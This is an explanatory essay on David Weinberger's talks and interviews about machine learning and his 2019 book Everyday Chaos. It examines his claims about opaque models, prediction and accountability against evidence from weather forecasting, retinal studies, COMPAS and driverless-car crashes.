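# David Weinberger's talks and interviews on machine learning and Everyday Chaos

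## Who Weinberger is and where he spoke about machine learning

David Weinberger is an American writer on how technology changes people's ideas about knowledge, business and the future. He trained as a philosopher, spent years in technology marketing, and has belonged since 2004 to what is now Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. In May 2019 he published *Everyday Chaos*, a book largely about the internet and machine learning. Machine learning software builds its own model from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A model in this sense is a representation of how some part of the world works, which people use to predict or classify things. In talks and interviews around the book, Weinberger argued that such software can predict well even when nobody understands how it does so, and that this is evidence about what the world is like.

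According to the CV on his website, Weinberger finished his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 1979 and taught philosophy at Stockton State College in New Jersey until 1986. He then joined Interleaf, a maker of document software, and left in 1994 as vice president of strategic marketing and "Chief Philosophical Officer". He also wrote gags for the comic strip *Inside Woody Allen*. With Rick Levine, Christopher Locke and Doc Searls he wrote *The Cluetrain Manifesto*, a website in 1999 and a best-selling book in 2000. They complained that companies saw the web as a marketing channel when people came to it to talk to one another. In Mind Tools' *Everyday Chaos*, an interview for a management-training site, he later conceded that the four of them had made a large mistake in assuming that the internet's values were bound to win.

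Publishers Weekly's *Deus Ex Machina* (2019) traces Weinberger's interest in machine learning to his graduate studies in philosophy, when he came to think that people become who they are through the tools they use. His standard example is the computer. From the 1950s on, people described their own minds as processing information. Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with David Weinberger* (2020) quotes a passage in which he asks what it will be like to understand ourselves in terms of machine learning, if that is the next such tool. He has described himself as a humanities major without a computer scientist's skills.

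He has also worked inside Google, which is relevant to weighing his views on transparency, meaning openness about a system's data, goals, performance or inner workings. His CV lists four roles there. From 2018 to 2020 he was writer-in-residence at People + AI Research (PAIR), a machine learning research group, where he edited and helped create a public site on the human and social effects of AI. He held a similar post in Google's Responsible Innovation group in the second half of 2021, then wrote part-time for its Moral Imagination group from 2022 to 2024 and for its Transparency group in 2024.

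He disclosed the first of these jobs on his blog. In his December post *Posts from inside Google*, Weinberger (2018) wrote that PAIR had renewed him for another six months. In a September post, about six weeks into the job, he had called it a part-time experiment in which he would explain machine learning to people who, like him, lacked technical competence, and reflect in public on what it might do to our ideas. Google expected him to be "an independent voice, an outsider on the inside". Neither post mentions pay.

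Weinberger's post at Google gave him a possible conflict of interest, but his opposition to general demands for explainable AI predates it. His two essays making that argument, one in *Wired* and a longer one for the Berkman Klein Center, are both dated 28 January 2018, some months before he joined Google's PAIR. He held the post throughout the 2019 publicity for the book, however, and a company whose products run on machine learning has a stake in how much explanation regulators demand. The Berkman Klein Center's *How Technology Affects Our Ideas* (2019) quotes his remark from a June interview that "transparency is a tool, not an end in itself", a view he had long held and that also suited Google.

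### The book in brief

Weinberger (2019), in *Data and our future*, says he spent six years writing *Everyday Chaos*. The book starts from a picture of the future that he thinks people have held for thousands of years. In *How Machine Learning is Changing the Way We Think*, an interview with the database trade magazine DBTA, he describes it as a set of possibilities that narrows as it comes closer, so the sensible strategy is to anticipate what is coming and prepare for it. Much of what works online breaks with that strategy. Companies run A/B tests, trying small variations of an advertisement and keeping whichever does best. They launch a "minimum viable product" with as few features as customers will pay for, then watch how people use it before adding more. They open their platforms so that outsiders can build things the company never thought of. Weinberger calls this "unanticipation",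 by which he means succeeding by keeping possibilities open instead of betting on one future.

Machine learning fits a little awkwardly into the argument, because it is valuable for predicting better, whereas the online practices succeed by declining to predict. Weinberger connects them by arguing that both succeed in a world where countless small particulars affect each other and a handful of general laws captures only part of what happens. He adds that the chaos has always been there, and that people can admit it now because they have tools that let them thrive in it. He told Rachel Salaman, the Mind Tools interviewer, that he had chosen to dwell on the positive and that machine learning had "quite serious problems", some of which nobody had yet identified.

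### The talks and interviews

The book went on sale on 14 May 2019, and several of the appearances were within a week of that date. The fullest list is on the media page of the Everyday Chaos website. Weinberger announced that page only on 23 June (Weinberger, 2019, *Everyday Chaos coverage, etc*), so he entered the spring dates after the events, and not all of them are accurate.

The largest discrepancy concerns Community Broadband Bits, a podcast about local internet networks. The media page dates the episode 16 May, but the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Community Broadband Bits Podcast Index* gives 19 March. The March date is right, because in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Transcript* Weinberger mentions "a book coming out in May" and jokes about preorders. The media page dates Hidden Forces' *Complex Systems, Inexplicable Models, & the Future of Prediction* 14 May, while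 a Swedish podcast directory lists Hidden Forces under 20 May. Weinberger (2019), in *Three Chaotic podcasts*, linked to the episode on 20 May, which is compatible with either date. The last interview in the group, Voices in AI's *A Conversation with David Weinberger* (2020), came out on 30 April, a day before the date on the media page.

The media page lists an undated C-SPAN recording of a New York book talk and a conversation with the journalist Jeff Jarvis. Thought Gallery's events listing, *David Weinberger on Everyday Chaos* (2019), has the two men at the Book Culture shop on 15 May, almost certainly the same evening. Weinberger also spoke at Data Summit, a Boston conference for people who manage data, in 2018 and 2019. KMWorld's *Machine Learning Challenges will be Explored in Data Summit 2018 Keynote* announced his 2018 keynote under the title "Once We Know Everything". McKendrick's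 *Cracking Open AI's "Black Box" Versus Keeping the Lid Shut* (2018) shows that he told his story of a fatal driverless-car crash that no one can explain at that year's conference. DBTA's *Conference Program* (2019) lists his 45-minute session on 21 May 2019 in a business analytics track.

Berkman Klein Center's *Everyday Chaos* dates the Harvard launch, with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, to 14 May. TWiT's *David Weinberger* (2019) dates an episode of the technology podcast Triangulation to 6 September. The Mind Tools interview is undated, but Salaman calls the book new and asks about *Cluetrain* 20 years on, which suggests 2019 or soon after.

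| Date | Appearance | Host or partner | Audience | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2019 | Community Broadband Bits, episode 348 | Christopher Mitchell, Institute for Local Self-Reliance | People interested in local internet access | Audio and full transcript |
| 14 May 2019 | Book talk at Harvard Law School | Joi Ito, for the Berkman Klein Center | University audience | Video and audio |
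| 14 or 20 May 2019 | Hidden Forces, episode 87 | Demetri Kofinas, a financial analyst | General podcast listeners | Audio and show notes |
| 15 May 2019 | Book Culture, New York | Jeff Jarvis | Bookshop audience | C-SPAN recording |
| 21 May 2019 | Data Summit, Boston | DBTA | IT and business staff | Abstract and preview interview |
| 23 August 2019 | Future Fossils | Michael Garfield | General podcast listeners | Entry on the Everyday Chaos media page |
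| 6 September 2019 | Triangulation, episode 413 | Mikah Sargent, TWiT | Technology enthusiasts | Recording and short notes |
| November 2019 | "The Metaphysics of AI", PAIR symposium, London | Google | Google conference | Entry on the Everyday Chaos media page |
| Undated, about 2019 | Expert Interview | Rachel Salaman, Mind Tools | Managers | Full transcript |
| 30 April 2020 | Voices in AI, episode 112 | Byron Reese, GigaOm | Listeners interested in AI | Audio and transcript |

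Of the ten, only Community Broadband Bits, Mind Tools and Voices in AI have transcripts, so they are the safest sources for his exact words. Show notes and abstracts are good evidence of the topics he covered but weaker evidence of what he claimed about them.

Mitchell and Salaman mentioned Google when they introduced Weinberger. Reese mentioned Harvard, the State Department and the presidential campaigns Weinberger had advised, but not Google. The DBTA preview of the Data Summit session mentions only his Harvard post.

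### How he explains machine learning

For listeners with no technical background, Weinberger starts with ordinary programming. In the Mind Tools interview, he uses the example of a business that wants to forecast its sales. It begins with a conceptual model in which sales depend on the number of salespeople, the number of marketing leads and other factors, and more leads mean more sales calls, or more effective ones. A person picks every factor and every connection between them, writes these into a program or a spreadsheet, which Weinberger counts as a form of programming, and then feeds the numbers through.

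With machine learning, the business just hands over "the buckets and buckets and buckets of numbers" it has. The software looks for relationships among them without being told in advance that some count salespeople and others count leads.

It helps to write out the simplest possible case, a forecast with two factors:

predicted sales = (a × salespeople) + (b × leads) + c

In the spreadsheet, a manager chooses values for a, b and c from experience. A learning program can start with arbitrary values. It computes a forecast for a past month, compares it with actual sales, and adjusts the three values to reduce the error. It repeats this through the records until the error stops falling. The arithmetic doesn't use the column headings, so renaming "leads" to "column 2" would produce the same values. In this sense, the software does not know what its numbers stand for. Engineers call the multipliers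 a and b weights.

Anyone can read a model this small, even though a machine learned it. But a neural network passes its inputs through many layers of such weighted sums, with simple non-linear steps in between, and may have billions of weights, too many for anyone to understand the model by reading them. Opacity means that people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output. Weinberger usually calls this "inexplicability". In both the Mind Tools and the Broadband Bits interviews, he says that people cannot understand the result "in some instances", and he never claims this is true of every learned model.

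He is less careful about the people involved. Someone has to decide to predict sales, choose which records to include, and settle how to measure error. Weinberger knows this. While at Google, he and one of its developers made a nine-part podcast, *TicTacToe the Hard Way*, about the many human decisions behind a single machine learning application. The "buckets of numbers" version is a fair account of where the connections in a model come from, but as an account of the whole process it leaves out most of the choices that somebody might later have to answer for.

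Mitchell raised the same contrast with him, using two game-playing machines as examples. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. Mitchell said that both look very intelligent to a layman, and asked why it matters that only one of them uses machine learning.

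In the Institute for Local Self-Reliance transcript, Weinberger says that a developer working with a traditional computer comes up with a model of the world that sets out what the pieces are, how they relate and which of them matter. These models are idealized but work well enough, he says, and nobody blames the spreadsheet if the factory catches fire. A machine learning system gets the data without the model. It goes over the numbers repeatedly and builds a network in which one data point may connect to thousands of others, weighting each connection by how likely it is.

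His answer mostly fits the two machines. Deep Blue's engineers worked with chess masters to write down what makes a chess position good, and the machine then searched through vast numbers of possible continuations and scored them by that standard. Nobody had managed to write down a good enough standard for Go. AlphaGo instead evaluated positions with neural networks, which DeepMind trained on records of human games and then on games the program played against itself. But its programmers also gave it the rules of Go and a hand-written search procedure, so it is not quite true that it started with no model of its domain.

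The factory fire is also a weaker example than it sounds, because a system trained on ten years of sales records with no fire in them would be just as wrong as the spreadsheet. A model that learns from data isn't limited to one person's short list of factors, but it is still limited to what somebody recorded. Weinberger's preference for learned models goes beyond forecasting, though. He thinks a vast web of small, weighted influences is a truer picture of how the world works.

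## Why he says machine learning can predict what people cannot explain

When Rachel Salaman asked Weinberger what was changing in how people predict things, he described three methods. The oldest is to record what usually happens and expect more of the same. The uncorrected proof of his book's second chapter gives the example of some American founders, who recorded first frosts and flowering dates in the hope of finding, say, that early daffodils went with wet summers. The second method is to work out the laws that govern something, then use them with current data to calculate what comes next. The third is machine learning, which he called "an elaboration of the statistical method" when speaking to Mind Tools, since it also looks for correlations in data.

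His example of the second method is weather forecasting in 1900, which he says used seven factors, including the density and warmth of the air. This is the program of the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes, who set it out in full in 1904. Bjerknes's seven quantities were pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind, and he connected them with seven equations from physics. In principle, anyone who knew all seven quantities everywhere at one moment could calculate their values at the next.

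Nobody could forecast this way in 1900. Lewis Fry Richardson tried it by hand during the First World War and published the result in 1922. He calculated that air pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal pressure, when it hardly changed. The proof chapter wrongly says his calculated pressure was 150 times too high. The meteorologist Peter Lynch later smoothed Richardson's starting data, reran the calculation with the same equations, and got a realistic forecast, so the error did not come from using only seven factors. Physics-based forecasts today still use equations derived from Bjerknes's.

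Weinberger told DBTA in 2019 that machine learning was already letting people predict the weather further ahead and more accurately. That was premature, since the main global forecasts still ran on physics, and most of their improvement had come from satellites, faster computers and better ways of combining observations. The example has become much stronger since. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using a learned model daily alongside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. In December 2025 the US weather agency NOAA introduced a learned model that needs 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent. It predicted cyclone tracks better than the physics-based model, but cyclone intensity worse. NOAA also introduced a system that combines learned and physics-based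 forecasts, which beat either kind alone in its initial tests.

The learned models still depend on physical laws, though. The European learned model trained on a reconstruction of past weather made by combining observations with a physics-based model, and it starts each forecast from an estimate of current conditions produced in a similar way. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the European centre's physics-based model beat leading learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Correlations learned from past weather may not hold at temperatures nobody has recorded, where physical laws still apply.

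### From a complex world to an opaque model

Weinberger disputes the belief that people who discover the laws of how things happen will be able to predict and manage the future. In a passage from a Medium article, reproduced in Gurteen's *Machine Learning and Complexity*, he says that humans have long been under this impression. His argument against it starts from the premise that countless small things shape every event. In the Institute for Local Self-Reliance transcript, he says that "everything affects everything else" and uses gravity as his model. Garfield, in *David Weinberger on Everyday Chaos & Thriving Amidst the Complexity*, quotes him making the same point about orbits: "It's not really a three-body problem. It's an every-body problem".

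His second premise is that learned models can hold a vast number of weighted connections between particulars, without starting from general principles and rarely arriving at any. He told Christopher Mitchell on Broadband Bits that people have treated their generalizations as truths when they are "more or less shortcuts", though he admitted that this description was unfair.

The third premise is that these models sometimes predict better than people can. The book's example is Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. It was unusually good at picking out people at risk of schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to predict.

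From these premises he concludes that the architecture of learned models makes them "truer representations of how the world works". If the world is a tangle of small influences, an accurate model of it will be tangled too. The model is then hard to understand mostly because the world is, and engineers should not expect to fix that. On Broadband Bits he hedged his conclusion with "seem to me" and "at its best, when it works". He was blunter two years later. Berkman Klein Center's *Learn from machine learning* (2021) quotes his essay in the magazine Aeon, which calls inexplicability "not a drawback but a truth".

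Weinberger made the philosophical version of this argument before the book, in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*, an essay *Wired* published in April 2017. The essay begins from Plato's idea that knowledge is a true belief the believer can justify. Weinberger argues that if the justification for a belief is a model nobody can follow, then knowledge is no longer entirely in human heads. Clark (2017), in a blog post with the same title, picked out the essay's boldest claim, that machines "may be closer to the truth than we humans ever could be".

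Demetri Kofinas took up the same theme when he interviewed Weinberger on Hidden Forces. The show notes, which give Kofinas's framing rather than Weinberger's words, describe learned models as oracles that break with both the Athenian demand for reasons and the scientific demand for falsifiable hypotheses. The second claim is wrong, because a learned model's predictions are as falsifiable as any others. Anyone can check a forecast of rain against the weather without knowing how the forecast was made. But we may lack a theory of why the predictions succeed.

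The first half is too strong as well, because a good track record is a reason to believe something. Weinberger accepts this in the proof chapter, where he compares learned models to aspirin. People took aspirin, first as willow bark, for thousands of years because it worked, and only much later found out why.

Gravity is an odd illustration of his first premise. Everything does pull on everything else, but most pulls are so weak that astronomers can ignore them and still predict eclipses centuries ahead with a few laws and a short list of celestial bodies. He needs cases where small influences add up, such as the weather or a human body.

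Nor does an unpredictable outcome have to have many causes. Take a number between 0 and 1 and apply this rule repeatedly:

next x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The system has one rule and one variable. If one sequence starts from 0.3 and another from 0.300001, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step on average, so after about twenty steps they no longer resemble each other. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists determinism among their defining properties. Chaos limits learned models too, because they also need a starting value, and small errors in it grow. Garfield quotes Weinberger saying that laws are real and helpful but "don't govern as much as we like to think".

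### Reading heart disease in the eye

According to the show notes for The Road to Accountable AI's *How AI Challenges Our Fundamental Ideas* (2025), Weinberger cited systems that identify the risk of heart disease from retinal scans, using correlations that human experts cannot see.

The best-known study of this kind came from Google. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients, then tested the networks on two separate groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. The networks estimated age to within 3.3 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by about 7 to 8.5 years.

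For yes-or-no questions, the researchers used AUC, the chance that the model ranks a person with a given trait above a person without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The networks scored 0.97 at telling men from women and 0.71 at identifying smokers.

Predicting heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years was harder. Only one of the two datasets recorded such events, and just 105 people in the test group had one.

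| What the prediction used | AUC for a major cardiac event within five years |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
| Retinal photograph alone | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and body mass index | 0.72 |
| The same five facts plus the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE, a standard European risk calculator | 0.72 |
| SCORE plus the photograph | 0.72 |

With so few events, the margins of error were wide and overlapped, but nothing here suggests that the network predicted patients' outcomes better than a short formula did. Adding the photograph to SCORE left the result unchanged. Remarkably, the networks did find that a photograph of an eye reveals a person's sex. This would be a stronger example for Weinberger than heart disease, because Poplin and colleagues say nobody had previously thought such information was present or measurable in these images.

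Later work gives the heart example somewhat more support. *Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022) describes a model that was up to 12% more accurate than a score based on the standard Framingham equations, although it also used each patient's age, sex and ethnicity. In people with type 2 diabetes, *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* found a retinal model about as good as a traditional clinical score. The image also carried information that neither the patients' clinical nor their genetic risk scores captured, which supports the idea that short lists of factors leave things out.

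The practical gains remain small. In *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, Rho, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed one of the most thoroughly tested commercial tools. The tool modestly improved the sorting of patients by risk, mainly for those at borderline risk. Most of the evidence came from a single research group, and no trial has shown that using the tool leaves patients better off.

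### Does a model that predicts well resemble the world?

Weinberger's own book has two good counterexamples. One is an armillary, a room-sized model of the heavens that Antonio Santucci finished in 1593. It put the planets in the right places with the Earth at the center and everything moving in circles. The other is Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine, whose makers accounted for the ocean's irregularities by imagining extra suns and moons. In mathematical terms, the machine added up waves:

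tide height = average level + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Here t is the time. The frequencies ω come from the motions of the Earth, moon and sun, and engineers found the sizes A and the timings φ by fitting them to past tides at each harbor. With enough waves, a sum like this can match almost any smooth curve, whatever produced it. Neural networks are flexible in the same way, so we can learn little from a good fit about whether a network's internal structure resembles what it predicts.

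The book also describes a model that does resemble its subject, a 200-acre replica of the Mississippi basin that the US Army Corps of Engineers began building in the 1940s. The Corps predicted floods by running water through it. Weinberger compares this with machine learning because both work without anyone first writing down a theory. But the replica used real water, which obeys the same physics as the river, so there was reason to expect it to behave like the Mississippi before anyone tested it. The only reason to trust a neural network trained on flood records is that its predictions have been accurate.

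Weinberger could make the more modest claim that if a learned model reliably beats the best short formula on new cases, the formula has missed some regularity in the world. That seems right to methodologists and laymen, and the weather results support it. But it doesn't follow that the model's architecture represents how the world is structured.

It is also hard to say which model would be the picture. Poplin and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data and averaged their answers. Each network had about 22 million weights, which normally start at random values, so the ten probably ended up with different weights. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Weinberger might answer that all ten at least combine many small, interconnected influences. But sometimes a simple model does just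 as well. An executive at the credit-scoring company FICO told him that the firm had compared its hand-built models with learned ones and found the differences insignificant. In that case, the learned model's complexity doesn't show that borrowers are complex.

Learned models also pick up misleading patterns in their data. The *Wired* essay describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, in which asthmatics appeared to be at low risk. They survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The correlation was real and would have improved the predictions, but sending asthmatics home because of it could have killed them.

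Weinberger attributes the discovery to a neural network, but Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, and his colleagues gave a different account in 2015. The researchers saw the pattern in a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data, and worried that the more accurate neural network had learned it too. They decided not to use the network on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Weinberger often says that people must check for such errors, but in this case they found the error because one of the models was readable.

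### Will the models stay opaque?

In 2019 he told DBTA that some data scientists thought they were on the way to solving the problem of opacity, while others disagreed. Both sides can find support in the retinal study. Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps of the regions that mattered to each prediction and showed them to three ophthalmologists, without saying what the maps were meant to explain. For systolic blood pressure, the doctors agreed that 98% of the maps highlighted blood vessels. This fits what doctors already knew, that high blood pressure alters the vessels of the eye.

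For diastolic pressure, the figure was 29%, and nearly all the heatmaps highlighted nothing in particular. Yet the networks predicted the two pressures about equally well, explaining 36% of the variation in systolic pressure and 32% in diastolic. The diastolic result is close to what Weinberger describes, a usable prediction from clues too scattered for an expert to name. But the heatmaps came from smaller networks than the ones that made the best predictions, so they are only indirect evidence of how the better networks worked.

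Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring things that doctors recognize. *Prediction of heart failure risk factors from retinal optical imaging* describes methods that first extract features such as the width and shape of blood vessels, then pass them to the model that makes the prediction.

Others try to work out what happens inside the networks. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which they traced some of the steps inside one of the company's language models. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin, and they found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento, which showed that this step produced the answer. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight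 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing.

In the *Wired* essay, Weinberger wrote that AlphaGo could offer human players no practical maxims. Another 2025 result bears directly on that claim. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar patterns of play from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. All four became better at finding the machine's moves. Weinberger had already softened his view by 2019. The proof chapter mentions one rule of thumb people drew from AlphaGo, which plays more cautiously once it rates its chance of winning at 70%.

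Weinberger's best defense is that a person can learn something from a model without understanding all of it. He points out in the chapter that an accurate account of some predictions might list thousands of factors, none of them dominant. That may well be true of some models, but it has to be shown for each one, and the complexity of the world isn't enough evidence.

### Unanticipation

Weinberger makes a separate argument for his other large idea, succeeding without betting on one future. He told Mind Tools that anticipation is a Paleolithic strategy, as old as the first person who made an axe for the next day's hunt. His example of the alternative is Dropbox, which launched as a minimum viable product with little beyond its core idea of letting people get at their files anywhere.

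Weinberger traces unanticipation to interoperability, the ability to use a part of one system in another. Anyone can put a JPEG image into an email, a page layout or a machine learning dataset, even if the person who made it foresaw none of these uses. Open platforms similarly let outsiders build on them through programming interfaces and distribute their work through app stores. BoffoSocko's *Triangulation 413 David Weinberger* (2019), a listener's note on one of the interviews, mentions Slack, an office messaging service to which companies can add pieces of their own.

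None of this depends on how neural networks work. The Everyday Chaos website lists unanticipation and interoperability as separate chapters after the one on inexplicable models, and programmers were sharing open-source code long before deep learning succeeded. However complex the world is, a minimum viable product makes sense whenever changing a product is cheaper than guessing what people want, which is usually true of software but seldom of bridges.

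The two ideas are even in tension. If machine learning can predict customers well, a company has less reason to launch an unfinished product and wait to see what they do. Weinberger also told Mitchell that interoperability "makes the world less predictable", because people keep combining things in ways nobody planned. The more they do so, the less the future will resemble the records of the past, which are all a model can learn from.

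## How he would hold opaque systems to account

Suppose a bank uses a learned model to turn down a mortgage application. If the applicant asks why, an answer she can follow would be an explanation. A reporter may ask what data the bank trained the model on, what goal it set and how often the model is wrong. Answering those questions is a matter of transparency. If the model turns out to refuse many women who would have repaid, a regulator can fine the bank or make it replace the model, which is a form of accountability. The bank could satisfy the reporter and the regulator even if nobody, including its own engineers, could tell the applicant why she didn't get the loan.

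Weinberger thinks it is often acceptable to use systems that people cannot understand. He argued for this in two essays of January 2018, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* and the longer *Optimization over Explanation*, and his later talks draw on them. Quartz quotes the longer essay as saying that some models work but "cannot be reduced enough for humans to understand". Simplifying them would lose the detail that makes them accurate. He would have society decide what a system should optimize, meaning which results it should pursue and what it may give up to get them. A regulator can decide whether driverless cars should favor speed or safety without understanding neural networks, and can then check the results.

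A few days later Weinberger wrote on his blog that the Quartz reporter "does a great job explaining it". He added that "some transparency is definitely better than none".

He supported requiring explanations in some cases. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, released in November 2017, he and nine colleagues concluded that, for the present, AI systems should meet roughly the standard of explanation that the law sets for people. The law requires people to give reasons only in some situations (judges usually have to and jurors don't), so the paper is compatible with his essays, but its emphasis is very different.

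### A crash nobody can explain

At Data Summit in May 2018, Weinberger made his case with an imaginary accident in which, according to McKendrick's report, a future driverless car veers off course and kills its passenger. People want an explanation, but there may not be one. Thousands of cars are exchanging data, each with its own opaque model, and some of their inputs may come from other opaque systems, such as weather forecasts.

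He then asked the audience to suppose that driverless cars had cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 5,000, and that making every car explicable would raise them to 12,000. "Are we willing to sacrifice 5,000 people a year for that?" By his own figures the number would be 7,000, so either he or the reporter made a mistake. He invented the numbers for the example, which only works if making cars explicable really does lead to more deaths.

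A real crash two months earlier fits the story less well. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car used learned models to recognize objects, but federal investigators still explained the crash in detail from the car's logs and Uber's design decisions. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off when their own system was driving.

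None of this required knowing why the network misclassified a woman as a vehicle. Thousands of networked cars would be harder to investigate, but the case suggests that people can often explain an accident without fully explaining the model. If the law makes the manufacturer pay whatever the cause, victims needn't wait for an explanation to be compensated.

### Do explanations cost accuracy?

McKendrick quotes Weinberger saying that "we make AI stupider if we want to make it more explicable". Weinberger had heard a more careful version of this claim in October 2017 at a Berkman Klein lunch panel, which he live-blogged in *Algorithmic fairness* (Weinberger, 2017), warning that he was paraphrasing. Margo Seltzer, a computer scientist who worked on readable models, said that opaque ones are more accurate in some cases, "but not always". Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, mentioned Cynthia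 Rudin's work on explainable models, then countered with Weinberger's idea that reality may be too complex to reduce to equations people can understand.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the strongest case against Weinberger's position in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions* reports that she wants people to abandon opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She also rejects the usual compromise, in which engineers build a second, simpler model to explain the first. Some of the second model's explanations will be wrong unless it always matches the first, in which case nobody would need the first.

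Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin and her colleagues used a program to find a set of rules that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. The rules, which a defendant can check in full, predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. Otherwise they predict no arrest.

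Where a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, as FICO found with its credit scores, Weinberger's argument from accuracy fails. It holds up better for a car that has to interpret camera images, where short lists of rules have never worked well. So whether requiring explanations reduces accuracy, and by how much, should be measured for each use. A company that wants an exemption should have to show that it tried a readable model first.

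### The pill and the refused loan

Seltzer also asked the panel, "Would you take a pill if you had no idea how it worked?" Zittrain replied that people do it all the time. Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist who studies fairness in algorithms, called this an example of relying on testing instead of transparency.

The comparison with drugs supports Weinberger, but it also shows how much work his approach needs. People trust pills they don't understand because someone other than the manufacturer has checked them. A drug company has to say what its pill is for, test it in controlled trials, give a regulator the results and report side effects after the pill goes on sale.

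Even good testing can't fully replace giving reasons for a decision. Suppose the bank's file lists somebody else's unpaid debts under the applicant's name. The model may be right about 95% of applicants and wrong about her, and an audit of its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake. She has to learn that debts counted against her before she can show that they aren't hers. Christopher Griffin, another panelist, said the public mainly wants to know whether a tool works, but he made an exception for litigation over a particular case.

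Seltzer suggested that a refused borrower might at least learn of one factor she could change. Dwork answered that finding an easy route to a different outcome isn't the same as finding out why the model classified someone as it did. Dwork is right. Many borrowers would find the easy route more useful to know, but it wouldn't tell anyone whether the refusal was fair.

Weinberger heard another form of the objection in April 2018, when he liveblogged a talk by Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in criminal justice. Green complained that courts treat an algorithm's output as fact, whereas a human expert would face cross-examination. Defense lawyers might ask how accurate the tool is for people like their client. That is a question about test results, so Weinberger's approach could accommodate it if someone made the vendor publish them. Vendors often plead trade secrecy, but Dwork had told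 the panel that cryptography can let a company prove that its algorithm has a certain property without revealing the algorithm.

Weinberger told Irish Tech News in June 2019 that transparency is a tool, and that he worried regulators would want AI to always be simple enough for humans to understand. He thought this demand might come from "metaphysical fears" about no longer being the species that can understand the universe. Such fears may explain some of it, but people who have lost a loan or a job usually want reasons so that they can challenge the decision.

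### Who sets the goals

If society is going to judge systems by their goals, somebody has to choose the goals. At Data Summit, Weinberger said people should choose them together at the design stage, and conceded that they "may want to set different goals".

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, mostly agrees with Weinberger on this point, although McKendrick presents her as the other side of the debate. In Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (2017), she considers software that flags families for possible child abuse. A false positive could take a child from innocent parents, and a false negative could leave a child with abusive ones. Before anyone can train the system, someone must decide how many false positives to accept to avoid one false negative. O'Neil says data scientists should not make this choice on society's behalf.

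In practice, people often choose goals without noticing. Green pointed out that a sentencing judge weighs deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and the need to keep a dangerous person off the streets. COMPAS predicts only reoffending, so a court that adopts it gives more weight to the last of these aims, without any public debate about whether it should.

Weinberger has doubted that the public will settle the hardest cases. One of the questions for society in Quartz's summary of his 2018 essay was whether a car should save one life if doing so would kill two people. In 2024 Jane McConnell asked him on her podcast, Imaginize World, about a car that must hit either an old man or a child. He said that, in the West at least, he didn't think we would ever feel entitled to decide, if only because of the political uproar. He recalled that a manager at a European carmaker had let slip that its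 cars would always protect their passengers first, and that more senior people had then repudiated the statement. If governments won't choose, manufacturers will, and they'll have good commercial reasons not to disclose their choices.

### Bail, hiring and buses

In his interview with Mind Tools, Weinberger named one area where he would wait before using machine learning, the American courts, which use it to help decide who gets bail and how long sentences should be. He said citizens will trust the courts only if they have evidence of how the system works and that it works fairly. Without that evidence, "that's maybe a good place to hold off". He added that people's assumptions about trust might change. R Street Institute's *How (and how not) to fix AI* makes the same exception for criminal justice, though it acknowledges that transparency may reveal little about how the most advanced models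 work.

He was referring to journalism that had shown such tools to be biased, most famously ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS. According to Harvard's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a set of lecture notes, ProPublica found that among defendants who went on to commit another crime, the tool rated white defendants low-risk more often than Black ones. Among those who didn't reoffend, it rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The reporters found this by comparing scores with later arrests, without seeing inside the software. So the best-known case for transparency in the courts is also a good example of checking a system's results, as Weinberger recommends.

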